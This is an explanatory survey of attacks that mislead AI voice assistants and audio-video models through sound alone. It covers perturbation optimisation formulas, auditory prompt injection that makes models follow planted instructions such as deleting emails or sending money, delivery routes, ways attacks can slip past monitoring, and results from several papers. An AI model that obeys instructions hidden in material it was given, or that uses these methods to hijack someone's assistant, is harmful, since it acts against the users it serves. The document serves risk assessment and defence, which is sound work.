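# How realistic are attacks on AI systems through sound alone?

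## How AI systems take in sound, and how an attacker can reach it

An audio-only attack is an attempt to mislead an AI system by changing only the sound it receives. The attacker can play a sound, publish a song or speak on a call, but cannot edit the text of a conversation, the pictures in a video or the software on a phone. A multi-input attack changes several inputs at once, such as sound, picture and text. Voice assistants, meeting transcribers and models that answer questions about videos all take in sound from places their users do not control, and some can act, for instance by searching the web or sending email. How far an attacker can exploit this depends a good deal on the path sound takes into the model.

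### From the air to an answer

Sound is a rapid fluctuation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) converted all audio for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), and many later models have kept that rate.

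The rate sets a ceiling on pitch. To register a tone, the samples have to catch each cycle at least twice, once near the crest and once near the trough, so 16,000 samples a second can follow at most 8,000 cycles a second (8 kHz). A higher tone does not simply vanish. It turns into a different one. Take a tone at 10 kHz. Sample number *n* falls at *n*/16,000 seconds, where the tone has the value

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 10{,}000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{16{,}000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n - 2\pi \cdot 6{,}000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{16{,}000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot 6{,}000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{16{,}000}\right)$$

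These samples are identical to those of a 6 kHz tone, so no later processing can tell the two tones apart. Equipment normally prevents such false tones by filtering out everything above half the sampling rate before sampling. A model that takes 16 kHz audio therefore receives only content below 8 kHz.

Young people hear up to roughly 20 kHz, so almost everything a model with an 8 kHz ceiling can receive lies in a range that people can hear too. Ultrasonic attacks rely on imperfections in the microphone, which shift part of the signal below the ceiling before sampling. An 8 kHz ceiling is common but not universal. The open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) takes 24,000 samples a second, which raises the ceiling to 12 kHz.

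Software next cuts the samples into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes how Whisper processes each window. A Fourier transform splits it into frequencies. A bank of overlapping filters then adds up the energy in bands on the mel scale, which, like the ear, separates low pitches more finely than high ones. Finally, a logarithm compresses the range between loud and quiet, producing a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. The logarithm helps an attacker somewhat, because adding a little energy to a nearly silent band changes its value in the grid far more than adding the same energy to a loud one.

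A neural network called an audio encoder turns the grid into a shorter sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. In *OmniVinci* (2025), 30 seconds of sound become 3,000 windows and then 750 vectors, about 25 a second. At that rate, an hour of audio would fill about 90,000 positions in the language model's input. The language model takes in these vectors along with the vectors for any text, and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

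Language models that take in audio directly typically rely on Whisper's encoder, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that started as a copy of the one in Whisper's large version, as did the encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). This gives an attacker some reason to hope that a sound computed against one model will work on others that started from the same encoder. However, further training makes the copies differ, and some developers don't start from a copy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio.

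### Three designs

The oldest design is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads it. A sound can change only the words the model reads, because tone of voice, distance and the presence of a second speaker are mostly lost. This limits the attacker's options and lets a filter or a person inspect the transcript, but it also removes the evidence that an instruction came from the television rather than the user. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) shows how an agent can mistake a false instruction for the user's. The attack was not audio-only, because the recogniser had been corrupted during training, but the rest of the system was ordinary. The recogniser inserted into the transcript a bank-transfer instruction that nobody had spoken, and an agent received the transcript as the user's message and acted on it.

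Audio-language models take sound directly as input instead of a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what reaches the language model. Of the 13 models attacked in the paper, nine pass on the encoder's vectors unchanged. Three round each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which turns sound into a string of discrete symbols much like text, and one does both. Tone, background noise and patterns that mean nothing to a human listener can all influence the answer, because the sound is not first converted to words.

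The third design adds video. Qwen3.5-Omni extracts the soundtrack, interleaves its vectors with those for the video frames, and aligns the two streams in steps of 160 milliseconds. It can also run web searches and call other software. In a model of this kind, pictures or text may contradict a false sound, but this protects the user only if the model gives the pictures or text enough weight.

### When material passes for an instruction

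In a text interface, a programmer can keep the user's request separate from the document it concerns. In a voice interface, both may arrive in a single recording. Chu and colleagues built Qwen2-Audio to handle such recordings. Users can give commands by text or by voice, and the model picks out a spoken command from a recording that may also contain noises and several people talking. No separate setting distinguishes conversation from analysis. If a recording contains typing followed by a voice asking what the sound is, the model should answer that it is a keyboard. To do so, it has to use the content and acoustics alone to determine which part of the recording is the request and which part is the material. A request spoken in a podcast has the same form as a request from the user. In auditory prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in sound that the user gave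 the model only as material to work on.

There is good evidence that plain speech is a fairly weak way to deliver planted instructions. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave two models documents containing planted instructions, once as text and once as synthesised speech, and counted how often each model tried to carry out the planted action. GPT-Audio-Mini did so 27.3% of the time when the instructions were text, but only 1.3% of the time when they were speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% with text and 15.8% with speech. The 15.8% rate still matters if an attacker can try again. Both models still answered most questions about the documents, so they had taken in the content. The paper's explanation is that models learn to follow instructions mostly from text. In a test of this explanation using images, three models followed planted picture instructions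 more often, by 13 to 19 percentage points, after further training on harmless instructions presented as pictures. If speech behaves the same way, which the paper did not test, each improvement in voice control will weaken this protection.

An attacker can also do without a spoken order by altering a recording so that the model writes the attacker's instruction into its own first reply. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, after finding that simply adding a prompt to the input failed against the models they tried. The instruction then stayed in the conversation history as text, and the model followed it in later turns. The user could read it there, which made this version easy to notice. Chen and colleagues used the same idea and report that it works even on models that cannot follow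 spoken instructions.

### What the attacker computes

The tool for this is a perturbation, a change to a recording, computed so that a model misreads it. Write *x* for the original samples, *δ* for the perturbation and *f* for the model. Let *L* be a loss, a number that is low when the model is likely to produce a given text and high when it is not; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. In the survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, the general problem comes in two forms:

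$$\text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{chosen}}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{right}}\big)$$

$$\text{both subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen output, such as a particular command, while in an untargeted attack any wrong or useless output will do. Untargeted attacks are usually easier because many more outputs count as a success. The last line limits the size of the change, often by capping the change to any single sample at *ε*. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole recording, and the result would show little about the model.

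The standard solution uses the method that trains neural networks, but adjusts the input instead of the network. Nearly every step from waveform to answer is smooth arithmetic, so software can work backwards from the loss and calculate how a slight increase in each sample would change it. The attacker moves every sample a little in the helpful direction, trims the result to the limit and repeats. One second of 16 kHz audio has 16,000 samples to adjust, and many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the output. Codebooks interrupt the calculation because rounding is not smooth. Chen and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, which worked less well on SpeechGPT, whose codebook has only 1,000 audio symbols. The chosen text appeared in 23% to 57% of trials on that model, compared with averages above 90% on the others.

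Two variations matter in practice. An attacker who tampers with a recording seldom knows what the user will ask about it, and so minimises the average loss over a set of plausible questions. And an untargeted attack need not involve the language model at all. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, looked for noise that drives the encoder's output as far as possible from what the clean recording would give:

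$$\max_{\delta} \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where *F* is the encoder alone. This takes much less computing, since the language model is by far the larger part.

Working backwards through a model requires white-box access, meaning full access to its internals. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. They have to experiment with queries, use ordinary speech, or compute the perturbation on another model they can inspect and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

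### How strong is a perturbation?

Researchers usually report the strength of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original sound relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

The scale is logarithmic, so each additional 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by ten. At 0 dB the original and the perturbation have equal power. At 28.6 dB the original has 10 to the power 2.86, or about 720, times the perturbation's power. Amplitude, the size of the swings in the waveform, is proportional to the square root of power.

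| SNR | Power of the perturbation, relative to the original | Amplitude, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 28.6 dB | about 1/720 | about 1/27 |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | about 1/3 |
| 0 dB | equal | equal |
| −11.5 dB | about 14 times | nearly 4 times |

The top and bottom rows correspond to published attacks, but both figures can mislead. Chen and colleagues report average ratios of 28.6 dB or more, but their method disguises the perturbation as an echo, and they measured it against a copy of the recording to which they had already added an echo. Measured against the untouched original, the change would be larger. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take sound, video and text, and used a variant of SNR that ignores overall volume. Their scores run from just above 0 dB down to −11.5 dB. They describe the attacks near 0 dB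 as low in perceptual distortion, partly because the spectrograms before and after scored as similar on an image-comparison measure, but those perturbations have about as much power as the soundtrack itself. SNR also doesn't measure audibility directly, because a loud sound can mask a quiet one close to it in time and pitch.

### Ways in

A perturbation can do harm only if it reaches someone's system, and the most direct route is a loudspeaker in the room. The attacker must be near the device, or control a speaker that is, while the device is listening. The sound also has to survive the room's echoes and the distortion added by the speaker and microphone. But the victim doesn't have to do anything. Sadasivan and colleagues imagine an attacker who plays noise in a public place to wake the assistants on strangers' phones and then give them commands.

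In an embedded-media attack, the attacker puts the perturbation into a video, song, voice message or podcast and waits for somebody to give it to a model, so the sound doesn't have to travel through a room. The attacker doesn't need to be present, and one file can reach many people, but the attacker can't control when it arrives or what the user asks about it. Chen and colleagues add two cases that require less of the victim. A participant in an online meeting can send the sound through their own microphone to a note-taking assistant, and some agents fetch media from web pages and messages without anyone asking about a particular clip.

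An attacker can also play background noise through the air while the owner is talking to the device. The device is already listening, so the attacker doesn't need to wake it, but the noise has to compete with a nearer and usually louder voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker of this kind who cannot access the model's internals, control the user's speech or time the sound exactly. An untargeted attack is easier here, because it only has to spoil the user's request.

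The remaining route is a tampered microphone or transmission channel. Hussain and colleagues list both among the practical ways to deliver their attack, although they tested only changes to digital files. An attacker who controlled either one could set every audio sample exactly, as in the laboratory, but would first have to break into hardware or a network connection. Someone with that access may well have simpler ways to do damage, and this is a borderline case of an attack through sound alone.

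An attacker using these routes is normally a third party targeting someone else's assistant. Much of the research on audio attacks instead studies users who want a jailbreak, meaning an answer the model's developers trained it to refuse. Such a user controls the whole input, can retry freely and has nobody to hide the attack from. A third party typically controls only part of the input, must cope with whatever the user says or types, and fails if the user notices in time. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a jailbreak's output usually reaches only the person who asked for it, so its wider harm is debatable, whereas a hijacked assistant can delete a stranger's appointments or send their money away.

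Success rates from jailbreak experiments are therefore weak evidence of what a third party could achieve. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier attacks on audio-language models by what the attacker could change. In eight of them, the attacker also controlled the user's spoken or written instructions. Only the 2023 demonstration by Bagdasaryan and colleagues confined the attacker to the audio material, and it set no limit on how large the changes to that material could be.

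## Three views of how realistic the threat is

Few researchers doubt that a computed sound can mislead a model when the attacker has access to the model's internals and can supply the sound as a file. Researchers disagree about what this means for people who use such systems. Some consider attacks through sound alone a realistic threat that the field has underrated. Sceptics think success in the laboratory is weak evidence that attacks would work on deployed products. A third view is that the practical danger lies in plainly audible sound, such as ordinary speech, which an attacker can use without computing anything. No single paper argues for every premise of any of these views, and some of the sceptics' arguments also support the third view.

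### Sound alone as an underrated threat

The case for taking the threat seriously combines arguments from Hussain and colleagues and Sadasivan and colleagues:

1. Attackers seldom control everything a system takes in. Coordinating false sound, pictures and text is technically hard, and the result is easy to detect.
2. Planting a weakness during training requires access to the training data.
3. Sound is easier to reach. It can enter through a compromised microphone, a nearby loudspeaker or a transmission channel, and tampering is harder to detect in sound than in pictures.
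4. Changing the sound is enough, because a model that combines several inputs can carry an error from one of them into its reasoning about the rest.
5. Sound played in public reaches other people's devices, so the harm does not stop with the attacker, as it usually does in a jailbreak.

If all five hold, sound is the most accessible way to attack a system that takes several kinds of input, and it can harm many strangers at once. Sadasivan and colleagues call it a "critically underestimated and rapidly emerging threat vector".

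Much of this is an argument by elimination. It ranks audio-only attacks as more realistic than attacks that need several inputs or the training data, but even the top-ranked attack could be rare. Hussain and colleagues make the attacker's job look easier in two ways. They compute one perturbation over many clips, so the attacker doesn't need to hear the recording in advance. They also prefer untargeted attacks, arguing that forcing a specific malicious output often produces odd behaviour that monitoring can flag, whereas an ordinary wrong answer may pass for a mistake. It is less clear who would gain from random wrong answers. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that users would stop relying on voice input, but this would hurt the company more than it would enrich anyone.

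Hussain and colleagues describe their own threat model as realistic and call attacks on several inputs at once unrealistic. Yet the attacker in their main experiments has full access to the model's parameters and gradients (the calculated effect of each small change to the input). Their description is consistent with this only if "realistic" refers to the inputs an attacker can reach, and not to what the attacker has to know. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume this white-box access, and defend it as a way to isolate the weakness and set a baseline. Their better argument is that releasing a model's weights gives every attacker this access. They suggest that companies consider their findings when deciding whether to release such models openly. They concede that their test left out dedicated wake-word detection and password checks before a payment.

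### Laboratory success and deployed products

The sceptical case is older and draws on research well beyond audio. Its premises are:

1. To compute a perturbation, an attacker needs either full knowledge of the target or a substitute model from which the perturbation will transfer. Neither is usually available.
2. Success with a file does not carry over to a room or a telephone line.
3. A perturbation quiet enough to escape notice is too fragile to survive playback, and one strong enough to survive is usually audible.
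4. Attackers rarely need an imperceptible change in the first place.
5. The model is one part of a larger system, and other parts can stop the attack.
6. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and cheaper methods than this are available.

It follows that perturbation attacks on real products will be rare, however high the success rates in papers.

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 18 attacks on systems that recognise speech or identify speakers, and found practical obstacles to carrying them out. Nine of the attacks required white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, which attackers are unlikely to have for proprietary products such as Alexa and Siri. The survey also tested whether perturbations made for one recogniser would work on another trained separately on the same data, with the same architecture, settings and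 random seed. They almost never did. The proposed explanation is that graphics chips introduce small random differences during training, which an attacker would have to predict. An attacker could instead work out a perturbation by querying the target, but this took hundreds of thousands of queries, and most services charge for each one.

One exception in the survey was a perturbation computed against Kaldi, an open speech recogniser, that also worked on the commercial system iFlytek. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using a further-trained version of the same Kaldi model, and warned that perturbations may transfer between a model and its further-trained copies. Many audio-language models now start from Whisper's encoder, so this kind of transfer may have become common since 2020.

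Abdullah and colleagues found only a few attacks that sounded clean to people and also worked through the air. These required white-box knowledge and physical access to the victim's audio equipment, could take hours to compute, worked only at short range and were sensitive to background noise. Only one attack worked over the telephone network, and it could not produce a chosen transcript. The researchers identified one family of attacks as more promising. These exploit the fixed signal processing that runs before the neural network, and they needed fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds. They could disguise a command as noise or spoil a transcript, but nobody had used them to hide a chosen command in clean-sounding audio.

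Later papers describe a conflict between keeping a perturbation inaudible and making it survive playback. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that a perturbation's small size makes it vulnerable to distortion during playback. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) observes that attacks designed to work through the air are typically audible to people. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), a single echo the attacker did not model can distort the signal enough to make the attack fail. Attackers can address this by computing the perturbation over thousands of room impulse responses, the patterns of echoes that rooms add to a short click, but repeating this for every target takes too much computation to be practical. The survey calls the step from simulation to working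 conditions "the defining open problem" and proposes perturbations that work on many targets without recomputation as the way forward.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether attackers need stealth at all. They sorted attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted attacker receives an example chosen by someone else and may change it only in ways no person could detect. The least restricted may submit anything. Attackers between these extremes must preserve some content, as a video pirate must keep a boxing match watchable, or must only avoid suspicion. The team looked for a real product where an attacker would have to work under the tightest restriction and found no compelling example. Subtlety might provide deniability or delay detection, but an attacker who couldn't manage it could usually do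 something cruder. For instance, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over more easily than compute a subtle pattern for it.

They applied the same reasoning to a voice assistant at home. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement so that the assistant unlocks a security system. Hiding the command helps only if someone who might become suspicious is listening, and if the assistant confirms the command aloud, that person finds out anyway. The hidden version is therefore worth the effort only when a person is present and the device stays silent. This was a narrow case for the smart speakers of 2018, but it is probably less narrow for an agent that processes a recording and acts on it without announcing each step.

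*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) extended the criticism to machine learning in general. At Facebook, spam has to pass several layers of defence that mix machine learning with other methods, and the sender may not learn promptly what happened to it. A security company supplied about 9,000 web pages from a single month that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a closer look at some of the others turned up evasion tricks that were decades old. Of the 88 studies the paper reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

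When Apruzzese and colleagues presented this work in 2023, they reported finding no incidents involving computed perturbations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. On their last slide about whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)". That caution is sensible, because a successful covert attack might never be recognised and reported, and none of their case studies involved sound. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, where simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical attack.

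A sceptic can also put the economic argument in numbers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one trained to resist such attacks. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks no worse than other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

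$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-A)+p}_{\text{ordinary model}} \;=\; \underbrace{1-A+z}_{\text{robust model}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = pA$$

If a system is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, making it robust is worthwhile only if that lowers its accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If one input in a million is an attack, the limit falls to about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, which the formula doesn't include.

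The argument's weak point, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge, is its assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. Mishearing a song title is almost harmless, while money sent in a false bank transfer may be impossible to recover. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, and attacks are again 1% of inputs, the same comparison would justify giving up nearly 48 points of accuracy. So the conclusion depends heavily on what the assistant is allowed to do. Raff and colleagues would usually rather change the surrounding system than the model. For example, they suggest that accepting calls only from registered phones would defeat one attack on speaker verification, which apparently required a room of known size and a set distance to the microphone.

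None of these critics rules the threat out. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical, but see attacks with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as companies close other security gaps, and advise banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models to prepare now. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They concluded that researchers often assume attackers have too much information, but that every threat model they examined applies somewhere in industry.

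### Plainly audible sound as the practical danger

If attackers prefer cheap methods and seldom need stealth, they may have no reason to compute a perturbation. They can just use speech. The case for treating audible sound as the main danger runs as follows:

1. Developers build assistants to act on ordinary speech, often with no separate channel that marks which speech comes from the user.
2. An attacker who uses ordinary sound needs no access to the model's internals, no optimisation and no series of test queries.
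3. Ordinary speech survives rooms, loudspeakers and telephone lines, because speech systems have to understand it under those conditions.
4. People can hear a sound without becoming suspicious of it, or without reacting in time.

An attacker with a choice would therefore start with audible sound, and defences against computed noise would miss the likelier attack.

In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sees only what an ordinary user sees, computes no perturbation and doesn't refine the attack through repeated queries. The attacker combines ordinary sounds so that the model misjudges the whole. Harmful speech may overlap with harmless speech, a harmless voice may run over violent or sexual background sound, or two speakers may discuss something dangerous while the accompanying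 text question looks innocent. Everything in the recording is audible, and a listening test checked that people could understand it. The method worked on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in about two-thirds of attempts.

In the overlapping recordings, the harmful speech is audible, but the team adjusted its volume and speed to make it stand out less. A listener who concentrates can follow it, but somebody with the radio on in the next room might not. Someone using these recordings would be close to the attacker Gilmer and colleagues describe, who only has to avoid suspicion.

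Sceptics' findings support the premise that ordinary speech survives being played through the air. Abdullah and colleagues noted that the distortions that ruin a perturbation barely affect recognition of normal speech. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that an earlier jailbreak using manually written speech worked about as well through the air as through a direct software connection.

The main gap in this case is that Yang and colleagues mostly model a jailbreak, in which the attacker supplies the recording and may also write the accompanying question. Some of their tests resemble a third-party attack. In these, the question is whether a recording is suitable for a five-year-old, and the model fails if it approves harmful material. An innocent parent could ask that about a file somebody else had made. But misjudging a recording is different from obeying it, and the *Render Before Reading* experiments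 suggest that planted speech is a fairly weak way to make a model obey.

### Where the views part

Each of the three views can be right for some systems. A perturbation that fails when played across a living room may work in an uploaded video, and a spoken command that works on a smart speaker may have no effect on a meeting transcriber. The answers to seven questions determine which view fits a given case.

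- Is sound alone enough? A smart speaker without a camera has little else to go on. A model that also receives video and text could notice a contradiction, and the argument of Hussain and colleagues depends on its failing to do so.

- Does the attack survive the air? The sceptics are on strong ground if small perturbations break up in real rooms. They would lose much of it if attackers could prepare one sound that works in most rooms and on most equipment.

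- Do media remove that hurdle? *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* considers attacks that work only as files to have limited practical value. That made sense when people mostly spoke to recognisers. It makes less sense once users hand recordings to assistants that can act. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks for a transcription and gets a model that agrees, then issues an order to delete all emails.

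- What must the attacker know? The answer depends on how much commercial products share with models anyone can download, and on whether a perturbation still works after a company has trained its copy further. Audible speech largely avoids the question.

- Who would notice? Silent ultrasound, faint noise in a song and a clear spoken order place different demands on the people nearby. It also matters whether anyone is present, whether the device replies aloud, and whether the person can still undo the action.

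- What can a defender filter out? Gilmer and colleagues stress the order of play. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a detector on them. An adaptive attacker, who studies the detector and designs the sound around it, takes that advantage away. Ordinary speech is a separate problem, because a filter that blocked it would also block the user.

- What does the system then permit? A false command that changes the music is a nuisance, and one that sends money is a theft. Password checks, spoken confirmations and limits on what an agent may do can contain an attack even after it has fooled the model completely, provided that the product has them and users leave them on.

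## Whether false sound alone can mislead a system that also has pictures and text

If models reliably checked sound against pictures and text, audio-only attacks would matter mainly for devices without a camera. Hussain and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They altered only digital files and used no defences.

Most of the experiments attacked VideoLLaMA2, a model from 2024, and some attacked Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The questions came from three benchmarks. AVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, Music-AVQA asks for short answers about musical performances, and AVSD asks for a description of a home video. The attacks changed only the sound, not the pictures or the questions.

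### One perturbation, six ways to compute it

For each attack, the team computed a single ten-second perturbation and added it to every soundtrack, looping it when a clip ran longer. They started from a recording of ringing bells and adjusted it using a set of training clips. One run took 20 to 25 hours on a graphics processor, which is a modest amount of computing.

They tried six objectives, each aimed at a different stage of the model. The most obvious lowers the probability of the right answer. The encoder objective resembles the one used by Sadasivan and colleagues, but measures the change in the encoder's output by direction instead of distance:

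$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{F(x+\delta)\cdot F(x)}{\lVert F(x+\delta)\rVert\,\lVert F(x)\rVert}$$

where *F* is the encoder. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Three objectives target attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets at each step. One reduces the weight on the video, one increases the weight on the sound, and one makes the whole pattern of weights more random. The last objective pushes the language model's hidden states, the vectors it passes from layer to layer, away from their values for unaltered input. A seventh attack adds all six objectives together.

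An attack succeeds when the model wrongly answers a question it had previously answered correctly. These results are for VideoLLaMA2, with all perturbations computed on AVQA clips. The last two columns give the volume-independent SNR and the power ratio it implies.

| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | SNR | Power of the perturbation, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% | −11.48 dB | 14 times |
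| Encoder | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times |
| Less attention to video | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% | −1.02 dB | 1.3 times |
| More attention to sound | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% | 0.33 dB | 0.9 times |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% | 0.05 dB | equal |
| Hidden states | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% | 0.56 dB | 0.9 times |
| All six combined | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times |

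The combined attack cut accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. Many AVQA questions require both sound and picture, so ruining the soundtrack should lower accuracy somewhat even in a model that combines the two well. Hussain and colleagues did not measure this loss by testing with silence or ordinary noise of the same strength. But random guessing would, on average, score above 3.9% on any multiple-choice test with 25 or fewer options, so the perturbation must have done more than hide the sound.

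The attention figures suggest that the combined attack works mainly by increasing the model's attention to the sound. The average weight on the sound more than tripled, from 9.0 to 29.2 on the paper's scale, while the weight on the video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. Confidence in the wrong answers was also nearly normal, at 0.85 compared with 0.93 for clean sound, so a monitor that looked for low confidence would have little evidence of the attack.

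### How far the result reaches

The high rates depend on the kind of recording. The combined perturbation flipped only 13.80% of correct answers on Music-AVQA. When the team computed an encoder attack on music clips instead, it flipped 89.07% on Music-AVQA and 2.30% on AVQA. An attacker therefore has to know roughly what sort of recording the victim will use. The AVSD results are harder to interpret. Even the weakest attack flipped over 41% of answers, but these were free descriptions that another language model marked as correct or incorrect. Without a noise control, it is unclear how many of those verdicts would have flipped after any disturbance.

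The rates also depend on the model. The answer-likelihood attack, with full access to the model, flipped 5.10% of correct answers on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.40% on Qwen 3 Omni. Perturbations computed on one model had even less effect on other models. After the encoder attack, Qwen 3 Omni's encoder output had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the clean version, compared with 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2. The paper gives no flip rates for the encoder attack on either Qwen model.

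Success depended heavily on how long the optimisation ran, so these low figures don't prove that the Qwen models are robust. On VideoLLaMA2, the answer-likelihood attack reached 10.27% after 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips, but 87.00% after 372,000 steps on 1,000 clips and 93.15% after 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips. A longer run might do much more damage to Qwen. For now, the 89% and 96% results show what can happen to one model when the attacker knows its internals and the type of clip.

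### The successful perturbations were strong

The low distortion Hussain and colleagues report, with an SNR above 0 dB, doesn't apply to the headline results. The encoder perturbation had about 1.5 times the power of the original soundtrack, and the combined perturbation had about four times. Of the three attacks with an SNR above 0 dB, the best flipped 56.21% of answers and the other two flipped between 15% and 17%. Strength alone wasn't enough, since the strongest perturbation flipped only 10.27%. But nobody has shown a 90% flip rate with a faint perturbation on these models.

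The amplitude limit was also generous. The appendix lists caps of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the largest value a sample can take and so allows a perturbation at full volume. It doesn't state which cap the main experiments used. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) capped its audio perturbations at between 0.8% and 3% of full scale, and noted that the noise was easier to perceive near the upper end of that range. The smallest cap in the newer work is nearly ten times the largest in the 2019 paper.

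In a separate comparison of caps, the encoder attack's success rate was 49.2% at a cap of 0.3, 51.89% at 0.7 and 73.51% at 1.0. All three are below the headline result of 89.12%, even though these runs used longer training. The team found that success rates were sensitive to the random starting conditions, so a favorable start may partly explain the headline result.

### What a clean picture is worth

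The idea that a second input protects a model is older than language models that take video. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, tested it on small networks that classify what is happening in a clip. On videos of 11 musical instruments, a network with both sound and picture was right 88.46% of the time, compared with 81.73% for picture alone and 59.62% for sound alone.

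They then attacked the sound and left the picture clean. Accuracy fell to 50.00% under the simplest of three attack methods and to 6.73% under the strongest, both below the 81.73% that a network that had never received any sound would have scored. On a larger set of clips showing 27 human activities, the strongest method cut accuracy from 72.42% to 3.87%, compared with 66.08% for a network using the picture alone.

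The network's design explains why. It computes a list of features for the sound, *a*, and another for the picture, *v*, joins them end to end, and gives each class *k* a score:

$$s_k = u_k\cdot a + w_k\cdot v + b_k$$

where *u*, *w* and *b* are weights fixed in training. The class with the highest score wins. For a false class *j* to beat the right class *r*, the attacker needs

$$(u_j-u_r)\cdot a \;>\; (w_r-w_j)\cdot v + b_r - b_j$$

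The right-hand side is the lead the clean picture gives the right answer, and it doesn't change during the attack. The attacker only has to push the sound features far enough to exceed it. The sum doesn't reduce the sound's influence when it conflicts sharply with the picture. Designs that mixed the two streams more thoroughly did even worse. Under the simplest attack, they scored between 28.85% and 35.58%, compared with 51.92% for the design that joined the features end to end.

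Large models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and several studies find that they usually follow the picture when it conflicts with the sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that in such cases models base even their descriptions of the sound on what is visible. The middle layers carry information about the sound, but visual information overrides it in the deeper ones. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) describes tests in which researchers muted one instrument in a performance or replaced the entire soundtrack. About 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were still wrong because they followed the picture.

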